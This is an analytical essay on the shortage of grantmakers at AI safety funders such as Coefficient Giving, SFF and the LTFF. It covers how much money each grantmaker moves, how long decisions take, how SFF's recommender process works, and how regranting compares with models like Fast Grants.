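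Other grantmakers change jobs but stay in the field. When Hazell moved from Coefficient to Astralis, Coefficient lost a grantmaker, but the number in the field stayed the same. Grantees also compete for grantmakers, whose work teaches them which jobs most need doing. Several grantmakers whom 80,000 Hours interviewed found it stressful to keep noticing gaps they could fill by changing jobs. Hazell says the choice may be close for someone who could either found an organisation or join a funder at a senior level.

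Funders also draw people away from other organisations. In the discussion of the 2023 round, one participant compared Open Philanthropy to Harvard, because it was the first choice of so many committed people that it distorted hiring elsewhere. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (December 2026) described the same pressure on a larger scale. Funders with new AI wealth and the social-impact teams at AI companies were looking to nonprofits and development organisations for staff, and would pay far more than those organisations could. A funder that solves its own shortage this way can weaken the groups it might want to support.

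### The missing foundation staff

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that AI safety funders were recruiting from too small a circle. He reviewed the public profiles of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the LTFF, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, three had a few years' experience at ordinary nonprofits, and two had held brief, unrelated posts.

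Open Philanthropy, Longview and the LTFF had all turned down his group, which then ran out of money, so he had a grievance. But the count does not depend on his opinion of those decisions, and he gave the funders a week to correct it before he published. Several offered corrections, but he said none of them changed his main point.

He based his case for hiring from foundations on five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges scored applicants against published criteria, giving up to eight points for providing the promised number of apartments and up to three for getting clients health insurance. He thought people trained in such methods would make funders' decisions clearer and less prone to personal bias. He urged funders to hire at least ten experienced grantmakers from mainstream philanthropy and ten political advocates, and to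 use headhunters if they lacked the time to recruit.

The replies he quotes are about scoring, not staffing. A manager at the LTFF doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Another grantmaker feared that an advocacy group with a target for meetings would book hundreds of pointless ones. No funder appears to have publicly explained why it has hired so few people from other foundations.

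A homelessness scorecard probably would not transfer well to research ideas and first-time founders, where there is much less to count. But foundation staff could be useful even if scorecards don't transfer. Large foundations employ people who have managed other grantmakers for years, and Hazell says the field's biggest shortage is managers. 80,000 Hours agrees that a grantmaker from a major foundation may be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, provided they learn the basics.

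Hazell wanted managers who already focused on AI safety. The case for that requirement depends on whether experienced managers take longer to learn the subject than good AI safety researchers take to learn to manage. Schukraft's team shows that people can change subjects within a year, but they were not managing AI grants. A manager who cannot tell a strong technical proposal from a weak one would have trouble catching a junior colleague's mistakes.

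### Higher pay, a lower standard or more training

Higher pay would help most with candidates who are choosing between similar jobs, or who worry that years of private work will make them harder to employ elsewhere. It would do less for researchers who want to keep doing research. Muehlhauser says that strong candidates turn down offers, but Coefficient has not said how many give salary as the reason. When one funder outbids another for a candidate, or hires the head of a successful grantee, the field may gain nothing overall.

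In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving also advertised several jobs for recruiters, including headhunting specialists, and offered $5,000 for any referral that led to a hire. Recruiters can find and assess candidates without taking grantmakers away from grants, which addresses a weakness identified in the 2018 review. The referral reward looks small compared with the $30 million or more that Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move in a first year. A larger reward might bring in more candidates, but it might also leave the same busy staff with many weak ones to review.

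Mendel asked why a team so short of staff did not lower its hiring standard. He expected the standard to be slightly lower in the late 2025 round than before, but thought that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term damage, and he acknowledged that the team might have the balance wrong. One possible harm is that weaker junior hires would later choose and train the next ones. Hiring someone less able is also different from hiring someone able whose ability the funder cannot yet judge. A funder could limit the risk of the second kind of hire by starting them on small grants or renewals for well-known groups, then widening their authority as colleagues learn how good their judgement is. SFF already gives temporary recommenders influence over grants without offering them permanent jobs.

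Formal training for grantmakers is scarce, and 80,000 Hours names only two programmes. Ambitious Impact, a charity that trains people to start and fund charities, teaches grantmaking and how to advise wealthy donors. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety centre Constellation, has included projects linked to grantmaking. Most people learn in another job first, such as researcher or grantmaker's assistant. Others practise by reading published grant reports and working out what they would have decided.

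A fellowship can test candidates as well as teach them. If Open Philanthropy needed about two months to see who suited its work, a fellow who spends several months working with its grantmakers has in effect completed that trial before applying. This should make hiring juniors less risky, and Hazell credits Astra with making them easier to attract. But juniors were not the scarcest group, and a few months in a fellowship cannot replace six years' experience. A fellowship also needs experienced grantmakers as mentors, so the funder may complete less grant work in the program's first year.

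One reader of Hazell's post wanted funders to have so many grantmakers that some would occasionally have too little money to allocate. The reader proposed finding people with a talent for forecasting, headhunting or clear reasoning, paying them well to train, and placing the best with funders. An idle grantmaker would cost only a salary, so some spare capacity could be worth having, unless the main shortage is of founders or good projects.

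Coefficient could have started earlier. Hazell said that it had "probably just straight up made mistakes" by hiring too slowly in the past, and that it might still be hiring too slowly. He gave no example, but he had helped run its hiring and generally speaks well of it, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

The effects of such mistakes can last for years, because junior staff become managers. For example, a hypothetical funder has four managers who can each train two newcomers, and half of all newcomers are ready to manage after three years. If each manager trains two people, the funder will have eight managers after three years and can take on sixteen newcomers. If each trains only one, it will have six managers and room for twelve. The funder could make up that shortfall of four sooner only by finding managers elsewhere.

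## How much money does one grantmaker move, and how fast?

How much is lost by hiring too slowly depends on how much each unhired grantmaker would have added. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Averages for the field are mostly lower and vary widely depending on whose money and which staff are counted.

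### What Coefficient's totals cover

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (work that brings people into the field and trains them). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants, which it counts separately, came to $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by September.

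80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million for AI safety. Coefficient supplied that number privately and had not published it as of August 2026. The two figures probably cover different sets of grants. Coefficient describes its $351 million as funding three kinds of work and does not mention AI governance and policy, which another of its teams funds.

Manifund added up Coefficient's public grant lists and found $324.3 million in 189 grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million in 43 grants from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The total of $409 million would match 80,000 Hours' figure, though neither Manifund nor 80,000 Hours says that Coefficient calculated the figure this way.

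The public lists are incomplete. According to Coefficient Giving's annual letter, its technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the list for the whole AI fund shows 189. Coefficient also adds grants late and seems to move them between years or funds. In the last two weeks of September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million.

The gap is much larger for 2026. By the autumn the two lists included 88 grants worth $287 million, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Manifund noticed that three of the year's best-known grants were missing: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Adding them would bring the total to only about half of $1 billion, so Coefficient's own statements are a better guide to how much it gives. The lists are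 still useful for estimating the size of a typical grant, as long as their omissions are taken into account.

### Money per grantmaker

In March 2026 Hazell spent about 20 minutes estimating how many people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He estimated 30 to 60 full-time jobs, with low confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raised the estimate to between 70 and 90. Nobody appears to have published a more careful count of the whole field.

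| Money in a year | People counted | Money per person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Hazell's 30–60 grantmakers | $17–33 million |
| $1 billion | Hazell's wider group of 70–90 | $11–14 million |
| $1.85 billion, from Manifund's estimates for all funders in 2026 | Hazell's 30–60 grantmakers | $31–62 million |
| $1 billion, Coefficient alone | 43 people on its AI teams | $23 million |
| $1 billion, Coefficient alone | 75 people, with a share of support staff | $13 million |

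Dividing $1 billion by Hazell's count of grantmakers probably understates the average each one moves, because Coefficient alone expects to give about $1 billion and the count includes grantmakers at other organizations. Using Manifund's total instead probably overstates the average, because that total includes some money twice and Hazell made his count before most of the year's hiring.

Based on Manifund's estimates for the other funders that find grants mainly through their own research, Longview expects to move about $11 million per person in 2026, Macroscopic $9 million and Astralis $8 million, including support staff. Coefficient's figure is slightly higher, at $13 million. Muehlhauser's $30 million counts only grantmakers, so it is fairer to compare it with the $23 million per person on Coefficient's AI teams.

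His figure is also specific to Coefficient. 80,000 Hours warns that a junior grantmaker at another funder probably will not move $30 million, but that a few million dollars can still pay dozens of people for several years.

Full-time grantmakers don't spend all their time on grants. Hazell guessed that a third of his work at Coefficient was something else, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and hiring. If that is typical, 60 full-time grantmakers do as much grant work as 40 people who work only on grants.

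### What one more person adds

The average amount of money moved per grantmaker would equal the effect of hiring one more only if every grant took the same amount of work and the new hire didn't affect anyone else's work.

A hypothetical team of 20 grantmakers gives away $400 million a year, an average of $20 million each. One grant of $160 million goes to a well-known founder and takes very little time. The remaining $240 million averages $12 million per person. A 21st grantmaker working at the same pace would add about $12 million a year, minus whatever colleagues fail to give while training the newcomer.

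The newcomer's own record could look much better than that. Suppose their manager hands them a $30 million renewal that a colleague would otherwise have completed. The newcomer has moved $30 million, but the fund's total rises only by the extra grants the colleague makes in the time saved. Muehlhauser's estimate is of the money a grantmaker moves. His claim that the money would otherwise go unspent for a year implies that most of it is additional, but he has not published the calculation.

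The best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Jake Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team had tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grantmaking in a year, and that he thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. Coefficient reports that the team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Three people were investigating grants near the end of 2025, so if they handled all the grants that year, each was responsible for an average of about $52 million and more than 65 grants.

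One would expect this if staff had been the limit and each new hire added as much as the last. But the team had also published a detailed request for proposals in early 2025, which helped raise its giving, and more capable AI models had made experimental safety research easier. A funder that expects to give more will also hire more, so staff and grants can rise together without one causing the other. Mendel was also recruiting when he judged the quality of his team's grants.

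The team's results also show that an average can be far from the typical case. The team moved $52 million per investigator, more than twice what Coefficient's AI teams expect to move per person in 2026, even though its average grant was under $800,000. It did this by making many grants, and a team that made fewer, more difficult grants could be just as busy and move much less.

### Where the growth came from

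If Coefficient reaches $1 billion in 2026, its giving to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding will have grown about sixfold in two years. The increase has to come from more grantmakers, more grants per person or larger grants.

Staff numbers have grown much more slowly. Hazell checked archived versions of Coefficient's team page and found that the number of programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled in the three years to the end of 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. Growth in the second period was 26 to 36 percent a year, and two more years at that pace would multiply the staff by 1.6 to 1.8. Giving per person would then have to more than triple to produce the sixfold rise.

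Hazell's comparison was quick, and it includes people who work on biosecurity and other risks. Hiring has probably also sped up, since Coefficient planned in March 2026 to add about 70 people across the organisation that year. But even if the AI teams doubled between 2024 and 2026, each person would still be giving away three times as much.

For the change from 2025 to 2026, the public lists give some idea of how much came from larger grants.

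| | 2025 | 2026, listed by autumn | 2026, with the three missing grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 232 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | $409 million | $287 million | $527 million |
| Average size | $1.8 million | $3.3 million | $5.8 million |

The average listed grant was about 85 percent larger in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient's giving is set to rise to about 2.8 times its 2025 level, so at that average it would also need to make about 50 percent more grants. If the average is $5.8 million, it could reach its total with fewer grants than in 2025. The true average is probably between the two, because the $5.8 million figure adds three well-known large grants missing from the list but not the missing small ones, which makes it too high. With either average, larger grants explain more of the latest increase than additional grants do.

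In 2025 the technical team's giving therefore seems to have grown mainly because the team added staff. Giving rose about as fast as headcount, so each person moved only slightly more money than before. In 2026 the same staff could move far more, apparently because each decision involved more money.

Some of the larger grants also cover more than one year (two for Redwood and three for Epoch AI), so part of the 2026 total may be money that Coefficient would otherwise have committed in 2027 or 2028.

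The length of the grant only partly explains the size of Epoch's renewal. Spread evenly over its term, the renewal pays about $23 million a year, compared with at most $8.5 million a year over the previous four years, so annual support rose to at least 2.7 times its earlier level. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and will expand its data work and study the economics of AI, so the extra money appears to be paying for a similar increase in work.

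In other cases, grants may grow faster than the work they pay for. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget more for computing power and to offer higher salaries to compete for staff. Some experiments require expensive computing, and a better salary can keep a good researcher from leaving for an AI company. But if a group of ten doubles everyone's pay and hires nobody, its grantmaker has moved twice as much money to the same ten people.

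### Shorter investigations and fewer approvals

Coefficient has also tried to reduce the work behind each grant. The technical AI safety team changed its approval process for the 2025 request for proposals, and by March 2026 other teams were considering something similar. That spring, Coefficient ran a project to find ways to speed up grantmaking more widely. Coefficient shortened investigations, cut sign-offs, and removed steps that delayed grants clearly above its bar.

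A funder can become much faster without being able to handle many more grants. Removing an approver may save only an hour of work, but if the proposal would have waited two weeks for that person to read it, the applicant hears two weeks sooner. If the funder instead cuts each investigation from 40 hours to 30, the same staff can complete a third more grants.

Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant in 12 days, but that doesn't show how long most applicants wait. One part of the investigation was easy because Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient does not appear to have published a median decision time for its AI grants.

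Coefficient Giving's leaders seem to have underestimated how much it could give. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the organisation's letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their limited time creating new organisations. By September, AI giving was on track to nearly triple. Berger had also said he hoped for an increase, so his warning was not a firm forecast, and Coefficient kept hiring in the meantime. Still, staff time was evidently a flexible enough limit for Coefficient to exceed a cautious expectation within six months, at least when it could make very large grants.

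### Why active grantmaking takes more time per dollar

Applicants already have an idea and a team, but in active grantmaking the funder's staff have to supply much of both before they can make a grant. Most of the founders they approach may say no, and the first grant to a new organisation is usually small.

Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call for applications to make time for this work, though Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people to do both. The *Request for Proposals* had a deadline of 25 January 2026 and was open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world. It typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

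Berger argues that the extra labour can be worthwhile because a new organisation may grow and absorb large grants that need little further work. He also thinks many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its bar but became possible only after its staff recruited a founder. Whether launching organisations saves staff time in the long run depends on how many succeed. In the following invented example, an ordinary application takes 40 hours, launching an organisation takes 400, and a successful organisation later receives two renewals of $20 million that take 40 hours each.

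| | Staff hours | Money granted | Money per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary application | 40 | $1 million | $25,000 |
| One launch, first grant only | 400 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| One successful launch with both renewals | 480 | $42 million | $87,500 |
| Four launches, one successful | 1,680 | $48 million | about $29,000 |
| Eight launches, one successful | 3,280 | $56 million | about $17,000 |

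In its first year, the launch moves a fifth as much money per hour as the application. If one launch in four succeeds, active grantmaking eventually moves slightly more money than reading applications, and if one in eight succeeds, it moves less. A funder might still prefer the launches if it thinks the resulting organisations do more good per dollar. But it would have to wait years to find out whether it was right, and a team that switched to active grantmaking would look less productive in the meantime.

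Berger's main example of an early grant to a project that later grew is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works there. Because the students started the project themselves, MATS is better evidence for making small early grants than for headhunting founders. Coefficient also chose this example because it succeeded, and has not published how many similar grants failed.

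Mendel describes a case in which he, as grantmaker, did change the plan. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 to pay for an experiment's computing. Mendel spoke to him a few times and encouraged him to think bigger. Further conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal led to a $1 million grant to try to found something ambitious in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They founded a company, Theorem, which later raised money from investors at a high valuation. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

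By the founders' account, a few conversations turned a request for $10,000 into a grant 100 times as large. They have every reason to be generous about their first funder, and the company later attracted investors, so it might have found some without the grant. But if they are right, active grantmaking can take little staff time when the right person has already made contact. Most of the time goes into searching for people who haven't.

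### Decision times at the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF published more about its workload than most funders in the field. Asya Bergal, who chaired it from February 2021, describes its growth in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. When she joined in June 2020, the fund had five managers and held three application rounds a year. She later let people apply at any time, which brought in many more applications, including, she thinks, good projects that other funders would have missed.

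| Period | Applications | Accepted | Money | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3 million | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1 million | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | $6.3 million | 19% |

The last row comes from Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, and gives the amount the managers recommended, of which the fund paid out $5.4 million. The fund received about 75 applications a month over those 11 months, slightly more than in a typical month the year before, and the managers accepted a much smaller share. In an earlier payout report, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues put the acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023 at 37 percent, which would make the fall even steeper.

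The managers were deciding on about as many applications as before but rejecting more of them, so the decline in grants doesn't mean they had become less productive. A shortage of money is the more likely reason, since the fund was also appealing for donations in 2023.

The managers did this work part-time, generally for 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal doesn't give their total hours, but they can be roughly estimated. Six managers averaging six hours a week would work about as many hours as one full-time employee. They would have about two hours for each of the 878 applications and would move around $9 million a year. That is close to what Macroscopic and Astralis expect to move per employee in 2026, although the LTFF's average grant was only about $35,000. The estimate overstates how much the LTFF moved per employee, because it leaves out the one full-time employee of EA Funds and the staff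 who processed the payments.

The strain delayed responses to applicants. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a small number of applicants waited a very long time. Bergal wrote that the fund could not reliably answer urgent applications before their deadlines, and she changed the application form to warn applicants.

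She thought much of the problem came from managers working part-time. They had other jobs and no formal boss at the fund. Under the old system they could plan for one busy stretch per round, but rolling applications gave each of them many separate deadlines. When FTX collapsed, the fund received more applications, and each decision became harder because the field had less money. The collapse itself also overwhelmed at least one manager with work.

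Adding managers would have helped less than expected from their hours alone, because applications could still have had to wait for the fund's chair, Bergal. She assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on those that only one manager had examined. New managers needed more of her time per application than experienced ones, and managers left often. Her proposed remedies included a full-time chair, or letting several senior managers check the work of junior ones.

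A former manager agreed in a comment that the fund should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The managers had considerable power but little training or support, and the former manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a group. Bergal also had difficulty recruiting because she was not convinced that people doing good work elsewhere should take on grantmaking as well, which she admitted made her less persuasive.

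To save time, Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on the fund's grants because its managers had too many applications to evaluate. She hoped some would still write them voluntarily, but they mostly did not. She still thought it was right to prioritize making grants, but having fewer reports made it harder for donors to judge whether the faster pace had led to worse decisions.

By 2025 the LTFF was making very few grants; Manifund found only 20 that year. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and states a response time of 6 to 8 weeks, but warns that responses are currently slower. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* did not commit to specific response times before the new team could meet them, so that figure is not yet a fair test of whether full-time staff decide faster.

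Other funders' times are hard to compare with these because some are averages and others are targets, and both depend on how difficult the applications are. BlueDot takes an average of 12 days for career grants of up to $200,000 and about four weeks for seed grants to new projects. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a new programme backed by the German investor Jan Beckers, aims to reply within 21 days, but the reply may be an invitation to a call rather than a decision.

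### Comparison with other large foundations

Berger compared Coefficient with philanthropies of similar size for which his team could find data. He reported that Coefficient was unusual in both moving more money and making many grants per employee. A couple of large funders moved far more money per employee, but they tended to rely more on regranting. Berger thought regranting could be valuable, but doubted that a funder becomes much more efficient by moving grantmakers from its own payroll to a grantee's.

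Coefficient had 217 employees by autumn 2026, according to Manifund. It directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025. If it made the 70 hires planned for 2026 and nobody left, it began that year with about 147 employees, which means it gave around $7 million per employee in 2025. In 2026, its expected AI grants and the $1 billion for programmes that GiveWell recommends would alone come to more than $9 million per employee. About half of that money goes to programmes that GiveWell has already evaluated, so the increase is weak evidence of how productive Coefficient's own grantmakers have become.

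The same problem affects comparisons between foundations. One that gives a university $50 million for a building will move more money per employee than one that gives 500 small grants to community groups, even if the second foundation's staff work harder and choose better. Comparing both grants and dollars per employee, as Berger did, corrects for some of this, but it doesn't account for how thoroughly each foundation investigates or how many of its employees run programmes of their own.

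Berger is proud of Coefficient's high ratio of money to staff and wants to keep staffing relatively light as it grows. But a high ratio can also be a sign of understaffing, because a funder with too few grantmakers would concentrate on large grants and leave the rest. If staff time is the main limit on Coefficient's impact, some of what Berger counts as efficiency may be a shortage of staff. To distinguish the two, one would need to know how good the extra grants made by a larger staff would have been.

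### What a year's delay costs

A new grantmaker who adds $30 million in grants this year usually produces less than $30 million of benefit, because Coefficient could otherwise have spent the money later.

Coefficient Giving does not quantify how much value money loses when it is spent later. If, purely for illustration, a dollar spent a year later does 80 percent as much good, the delayed $30 million would do as much good as $24 million spent now, and the gain from the hire would be worth $6 million.

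The gain is larger if the delay lasts longer. A fund that is short of staff this year may also be short next year, so the same $30 million could remain unspent, or granting it could delay other grants. The figures below assume that the money loses a further 20 percent of its value each year.

| Delay without the hire | Value of the $30 million when spent | Gain from spending it now |
|---|---|---|
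| 1 year | $24.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 2 years | $19.2 million | $10.8 million |
| 3 years | $15.4 million | $14.6 million |
| 5 years | $9.8 million | $20.2 million |
| Never spent | $0 | $30.0 million |

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years may think that 80 percent is much too high. If delayed money kept only half its value, a one-year delay would cost $15 million. Others may expect better projects to appear next year and think that delayed money would keep all its value, in which case the hire would gain nothing.

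Two adjustments reduce the gain. First, unspent money can earn a return. At 5 percent, the $30 million would grow to $31.5 million after a year. At 80 percent of its value, that is worth $25.2 million, so the gain falls to $4.8 million. Second, other funders might have supported some of the projects in the meantime. If they would have covered a third of them just as quickly, two-thirds of the gain remains, or $3.2 million.

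That is about a tenth of the headline figure, but it may still be a very good return on one employee. If salary, support and training cost $400,000 a year, the hire would add grants worth eight times that amount. Calling this a good return assumes that the added grants are as good as the ones the team already makes. If they do half as much good per dollar, and the money could otherwise fund a grant of the usual quality next year, waiting would do more good.

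## Can money be given well with fewer grantmakers?

A funder with more money than its grantmakers can handle has alternatives to hiring more of them. It can rely on the judgement of people with other jobs, spend less time on each decision, or make fewer, larger grants. If the resulting grants are nearly as good as those of a fully staffed foundation, the shortage of grantmakers comes partly from how funders choose to work.

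### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF has tested this idea for longer than any other funder of catastrophic-risk work. It recruits temporary recommenders for each round instead of keeping a permanent team of grantmakers. The recommenders express their opinions as numbers, and SFF uses software to calculate grants from them.

Applicants start with a long form, which includes a request for a quick "speculation grant" from one of the roughly 40 people to whom SFF has given budgets. Approval guarantees the application a place in the main round. Recommenders skim the applications, rate from 0 to 4 how much they want to investigate each one, and divide up the work. For each application they assess, they draw a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. They then read one another's notes, argue, and redraw their curves.

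The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of giving each one more money to distribute. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the donor can then simulate many ways of dividing the money and adjust the final amounts. In the simulation, recommenders take turns giving a slice of money to the applicant they most value funding further, given what it has already received, until the money runs out.

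Suppose two recommenders each have $200,000 to give away in $100,000 slices. The numbers below are invented and show how much good each recommender expects a slice to do.

| | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, first slice | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Project A, second slice | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Project B, first slice | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Project C, first slice | 1 | 9 | 5 |
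| Project C, second slice | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

The first recommender gives both slices to A, and the second gives both to C. C receives $200,000 although the first recommender thinks it nearly worthless, and B, which both recommenders quite like, gets nothing. A committee that ranked the slices by average would have given A $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each.

The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system deliberately favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In 2025 the recommenders worked in separate groups, called tracks, and often disagreed. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, received a recommendation of $1.5 million, with $1.42 million coming from the six people on the main track. PIBBSS, an AI safety research group, got $1.01 million, including $12,000 from the main track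 and nearly all the rest from a track of three people.

### Thirty hours and two hundred applications

SFF tells recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, writes that he has sometimes spent several times as long. In 2026 he still felt short of time, though he had evaluated many of the applicants before. More than 200 applications had passed the first filter, and he found it impossible to keep so many in mind, even with extensive notes. He thought the process was clearly breaking down. He also spent some of the time returning to every application several times, which he found fairly unproductive.

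Another recommender from that round was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF asked recommenders to rate 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The applications were so long that the author read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Many recommenders had little grantmaking experience, and some drew curves that did not match their views. One recommender implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of the curves after the author objected. A commenter who may have been that recommender thought the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticisms.

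The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications. Even so, someone who kept to 30 hours would have less than 36 minutes for each, because meetings and skimming also took time. He said the number of applications to skim had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. He defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with the careful ones for attention.

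The round was slow as well as rushed. Applicants waited five months from the deadline to a decision, and SFF ran only one round a year. Speculation grants get money to some applicants sooner, and SFF's grantors approved more than $8 million in such grants in April and May 2026.

Despite all this, the critic guessed that SFF's grants produce more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. If money loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, as in the earlier illustration, a hurried process that achieves 60 percent of the possible value is worse than waiting two years for a careful one, but better than waiting three. The guess comes from one recommender, and SFF does not appear to have published a study of what its grants achieved.

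SFF also saves less labour than its use of part-time recommenders implies, because it uses less expert time but needs more work on software and administration. Twelve recommenders directed $34.3 million in 2025. If each worked 30 hours, that is about $95,000 per hour, or $32,000 if they worked three times as long. Coefficient's AI teams move roughly $13,000 per working hour, based on $23 million per person a year. But Manifund has estimated that SFF has the equivalent of eight to ten full-time staff, so SFF moved only about $3.5–4.4 million per employee in 2025. By the same estimates, Coefficient's AI work moved $5–6 million per employee that year, with support staff included.

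Those costs don't have to rise in proportion to its giving, because a donor who likes the recommendations can add money at the end. In nine of the twelve rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results, the total exceeded the top of SFF's estimate. In the first half of 2023, it reached $21 million against an estimate of $10 million.

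The curves also show where extra money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated distributing another $15 million, of which METR would have received $1.21 million and Palisade $460,000. Producing such a list takes little new investigation. But the simulation spread the money over more than 50 recipients, and none would have received close to the $10 million that Scott Alexander thought METR and Palisade could each absorb.

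### Letting other people make the grants

Regranting delegates more than SFF's main round does, because the donor gives other people a budget and lets them make or recommend grants. These people may already know the applicant. A researcher who has worked with an applicant for two years can decide on a $30,000 grant in an afternoon, while a grantmaker who has never met the applicant would need references.

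SFF's speculation grants allow a partial check on such quick decisions, because recommenders later assess many of the same groups. In 2024, speculation grantors gave about $4.8 million to groups that the recommenders later recommended in the main round. Of this, $850,000, or 18 percent, was in excess of what the recommenders thought the groups should get. More than half of the excess went to one lab at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 when the recommenders thought it should get $32,000. In 2025, the excess fell to about 9 percent.

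These figures leave out any group that received a quick grant and then no recommendation at all, so they understate the disagreement. The recommenders were also in a hurry and could have been wrong. Still, for most of the money, a second look did not lead to a smaller grant.

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It estimates that in 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million with the equivalent of one full-time employee, and says it can complete grants in days. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as the programme's main success story. Timaeus started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, and SFF later recommended $343,000 and then $276,000 for it. It has since merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant.

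Manifund, which was raising money for the next year's programme, argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. A few successes can show that regrantors sometimes find a good group early, but not how often. Resolution's grant also reflects Coefficient's opinion of Geoffrey Irving and his plans, so the people who backed Timaeus deserve only part of the credit. To judge the programme, one would want to know what happened to every group that regrantors funded in 2023.

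The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a much larger scale. It launched in February 2022 with a core team of about five people, and by the end of June it had committed roughly $130 million to about 260 grants and investments. More than 100 regrantors made most of these, but their grants and investments accounted for only about a quarter of the money. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted around 70. The staff chose only about 25 projects themselves, but those received more than half the total. Much of the fund's speed therefore came from a few large decisions by its staff, as at Coefficient in 2026.

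Nobody can fairly judge how good those grants were. FTX collapsed before most projects had time to produce results, and the fund's team resigned. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others had to set money aside in case the bankrupt company's creditors demanded it back. A project that closed in 2023 may have been a poor choice or may just have lost its funder. The fund did show that a handful of people can commit $130 million in four months. But quick scrutiny of grantees offers no protection when the donor is the problem, and this money turned out to come from a fraud.

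### Decisions in 48 hours, and gifts in the billions

The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. The application form took less than half an hour to complete, and the founders promised a decision within 48 hours. About 4,000 applications arrived in the first week, and a panel that began with about 20 reviewers sorted them. The programme eventually gave more than $50 million to over 260 projects. In a later survey by the founders, 64 percent of responding recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant.

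Recipients have reason to praise a funder, and the survey could not compare their projects with rejected ones. Conditions also suited quick decisions unusually well, in ways that would not apply to a new AI policy group. Most applicants were established scientists whose universities had already vetted them. Reviewers worked in the same fields, so they could judge a proposed test or treatment from a short description. Some results arrived within months.

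MacKenzie Scott, a novelist and former wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, gives far more. By the end of 2025 she had given away about $26 billion, mostly in large gifts that recipients can spend as they like. In late 2020 she announced $4.2 billion for 384 organisations after four months' work. Her advisers started with 6,490 candidates, researched 822 of them in more depth, and set 438 of those aside for the time being. Most never applied. Scott relied heavily on outside consultants, so the number of people involved is unclear.

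The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, followed recipients of Scott's gifts for three years. The median gift was $5 million, compared with about $100,000 from a typical large foundation. Most recipients said the money had strengthened their finances and their work, and few reported the crisis that critics had expected once it ran out. The centre has itself received a large gift from Scott, and it relied mainly on recipients' own accounts. The study is stronger evidence about whether a sudden large gift damages a charity than about how much good the money did.

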